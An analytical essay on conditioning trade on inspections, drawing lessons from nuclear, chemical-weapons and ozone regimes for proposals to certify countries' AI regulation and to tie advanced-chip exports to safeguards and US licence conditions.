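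The suppliers discussed making the Additional Protocol a general condition of supply in 2005, but by August 2021 they had not agreed to do so. The group decides by consensus among 48 governments, and some members had no protocol in force. The condition would have stopped Argentina and Brazil from importing parts for their own reactors, and would have threatened China's sales to Pakistan. Although South Africa had signed a protocol, it also objected when the group proposed the condition for enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010).

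A 2011 compromise covered only that technology and let Argentina and Brazil qualify through their joint inspection agency, which carried out 105 inspections in 2019. Suppliers evidently find it hard to demand inspections that some of them refuse to accept.

### Chemicals and ozone

The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member if its government certifies that the buyer will use them for permitted purposes and not pass them on. A country that wants normal trade in these chemicals has to join the convention and admit the OPCW's inspectors.

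Customs laboratories can identify a listed chemical, but members had to decide at what concentration the trade conditions would apply. They exempted packaged consumer goods and mixtures containing no more than 1 per cent of a Schedule 2 toxic chemical or 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 ingredient.

The threat of lost trade seems to have influenced the United States. American chemical companies warned that staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it came into force. But Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still not parties, and Syria joined because of the threat of air strikes, not the trade ban.

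The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went further by restricting trade in finished products. Its parties banned imports of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid the bans by supplying data and satisfying the parties that it was following the protocol's rules.

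*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) says that American industry supported the Protocol partly because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

The Protocol also required its parties to consider banning imports from non-parties of products made with CFCs but not containing them. Electronics factories, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that then evaporated. A customs officer could test the coolant in a refrigerator but would find almost no CFC on a cleaned board. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible. Customs officers would have needed to know how foreign factories had cleaned the boards in every radio and car. Inspectors at the factories could have found out, but non-parties had not agreed to admit them. Enforcing the ban would therefore have required the kind of access that trade conditions are supposed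 to obtain.

Every member of the United Nations had joined the Protocol by 2009. The trade measures probably helped, but so did cheaper substitutes and a fund that paid developing countries' costs. The Protocol relies on reports from its parties and has no inspectors of its own. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China was a party, so the trade bans did not apply to it.

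### Three ways to attach conditions to AI

Trager and colleagues would apply the idea to whole countries. An International AI Organization would certify countries that regulate civilian AI well enough. Certified countries would refuse to import goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. A country might have to enact both bans to keep its own certificate, so that nobody could profit by trading with uncertified countries.

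The model comes partly from aviation, where the American regulator checks whether other countries' regulators meet international standards and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes controlling only exports. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an International AI Agency had found to be following its safeguards. This condition copies the article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA safeguards.

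The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports on its own authority. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule set baseline security requirements for approved foreign data centres, which Hogan Lovells (2025) says were to apply from January 2026. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, some applicants also had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country.

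The November 2026 rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and licences now depend mainly on where the chips are going, who owns the buyer and who rents the computing. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions for H200 sales to China.

| | What officials must recognise | Who inspects | What a refusing country or operator loses |
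|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Goods made with AI from uncertified countries; chips | National regulators, which the new organisation audits | Sales to certified countries, and perhaps chips |
| Belfield | Advanced chips | An international agency, at first mostly from a distance | New generations of chips |
| American licences | Advanced chips, who owns the buyer, and who rents the computing | Mainly the operator itself | Future American chips |

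### What could officials recognise?

The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues has the same weakness as the 1993 ozone proposal. If an engineer designs a car's brakes with help from a model trained in an uncertified country, the brakes will carry no trace of it. AI is harder to trace than a cleaning solvent, because anyone can run a published model anywhere. If China were uncertified and a German company used the Chinese model Kimi K3, the company's goods would come from a certified country but have uncertified AI in their supply chain, and customs officers would have to rely on the company to tell them so.

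Aviation is a poor comparison here too, because an airliner displays its country's registration on the fuselage and software has no equivalent marking. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. A narrower ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be more practical, because a regulator could at least find the companies selling those services.

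This difficulty is much smaller for AI chips. Belfield estimates that the most advanced ones make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so officials could leave almost all of the chip trade alone. Many steps in making AI chips also have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59.

American officials can also recognise the chips, but they cannot tell whether a data centre is renting them to a Chinese company. BIS relies partly on its control over future shipments. Morrison Foerster quotes its warning that data centres already serving such companies must get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators that plan to expand therefore have good reason to comply, but BIS cannot carry out the threat until it learns about the customer.

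### Who would inspect?

Trager and colleagues would leave most inspection of companies to each country's own regulator, because foreign inspectors might learn how to build the most advanced models. The international organisation would check whether the regulator was competent and the country's laws were adequate. It might require countries to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A country without experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

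This makes certification much easier to accept than a visit from a rival's inspectors, but a rival would learn less from it. An auditor could confirm that a regulator has staff and powers without discovering that the government had told the regulator to ignore one data centre. The plan also excludes AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. It therefore seems better suited to dealing with careless companies than with governments that cheat.

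The precedents that Trager and colleagues cite have the same limit. They note that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. But aircraft also improved, and most governments want to prevent crashes of their own airliners anyway. The share of countries complying with international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but it is hard to tell whether criminals laundered less money.

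Belfield's agency would eventually inspect data centres itself. It would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with what they did, then monitor chips remotely, and later visit the largest clusters to examine chips chosen at random. Belfield warns that this could take a long time, since the IAEA needed thirteen years to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections.

He also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because China is angry about the export controls and Western countries fear spying. Its inspectors would then have no access to the main rival's data centres. They could still stop a third country from becoming a "compute haven", where companies go to escape regulation.

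### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think these restrictions could comply with international trade law. Governments may restrict trade to protect life and health if they do not discriminate arbitrarily, and may act to protect their "essential security interests". A tribunal would ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim. The import ban looks weakest on how much it would contribute, because customs officers could hardly enforce it.

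An American law on shrimp is a close precedent. The United States barred shrimp from countries that did not require fishing nets with escape hatches for turtles. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that a rule about how people catch shrimp could be lawful. But it faulted the United States partly for refusing shrimp caught with the right nets only because they came from an uncertified country. The United States began to admit such shipments, and won when Malaysia challenged the revised rules in 2001.

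A system that certifies only whole countries could fail for the same reason. Its members could admit individual products that met the standard, but someone would then have to check how each one was made, which certification was supposed to make unnecessary.

WTO law may matter less in practice than it once did. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and governments have since blocked rulings by appealing to it. An exporting country that objected to a ban might be more likely to retaliate than to sue.

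### Do chips give suppliers enough leverage?

Chatham House argues that chip controls are a poor bargaining tool. Smugglers get around them, and developers such as China's DeepSeek have found ways to build strong models with less computing power. Much of AI's value also comes from widespread use, often of smaller models that do not need the best chips.

Under the opening formula, this leverage could fade. In that example, inspection was worth accepting until the buyer could replace 70 per cent of the goods' value. A country that can replace 20 per cent today and gains ten percentage points a year from its own factories would reach 70 per cent in five years. It might get there sooner if suppliers' conditions led it to invest more.

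Belfield's best reply is that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a buyer that refuses inspection falls further behind with each one. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power. Companies would still want chips if their methods became more efficient, because a company that halves the computing a model needs can train two models, or a larger one.

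The reply is strong for countries that want to compete at the frontier but have no chip industry, such as the United Arab Emirates. It is much weaker for China, which has already restricted H200 imports, apparently to protect its own manufacturers. If China turns down chips that come without inspections, it is unlikely to accept inspections to get them. Belfield also wrote when American controls cut China off from advanced chips, so he could present his agreement as a way to regain access. Since January 2026, China has had a chance to buy some of these chips without joining such an agreement.

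Chatham House's complaint about inconsistency may matter more for bargaining. The United States has changed its chip rules repeatedly since January 2025, and a government that admits inspectors in exchange for chips needs to believe the chips will keep coming. Chatham House recommends combining chip controls with limits on large training runs and checks on who uses AI through the cloud, under rules that allies share.

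Resentment is also likely to depend on whether buyers can meet the conditions. For example, the November rule exempts American companies in Malaysia or Brazil from the licence requirement, but not a local company with equally good security. The local company cannot earn the exemption by improving its security, so the exemption gives it no reason to accept closer checks.

The proposal from rebuilding.tech would have rewarded chip security instead. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The proposal would have cut this limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but kept the higher limit for chips with location verification or protection against misuse. A smuggler with 20 front companies could then have obtained 4,000 ordinary chips a year instead of about 34,000. Customs officers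 would only have had to check whether a chip model was on the approved list.

BIS has since rescinded most of the rule that the proposal would have amended, but the same condition could go into individual licences. The proposal does not recommend this for China or Russia, because a government with physical access to the chips might be able to defeat their security features.
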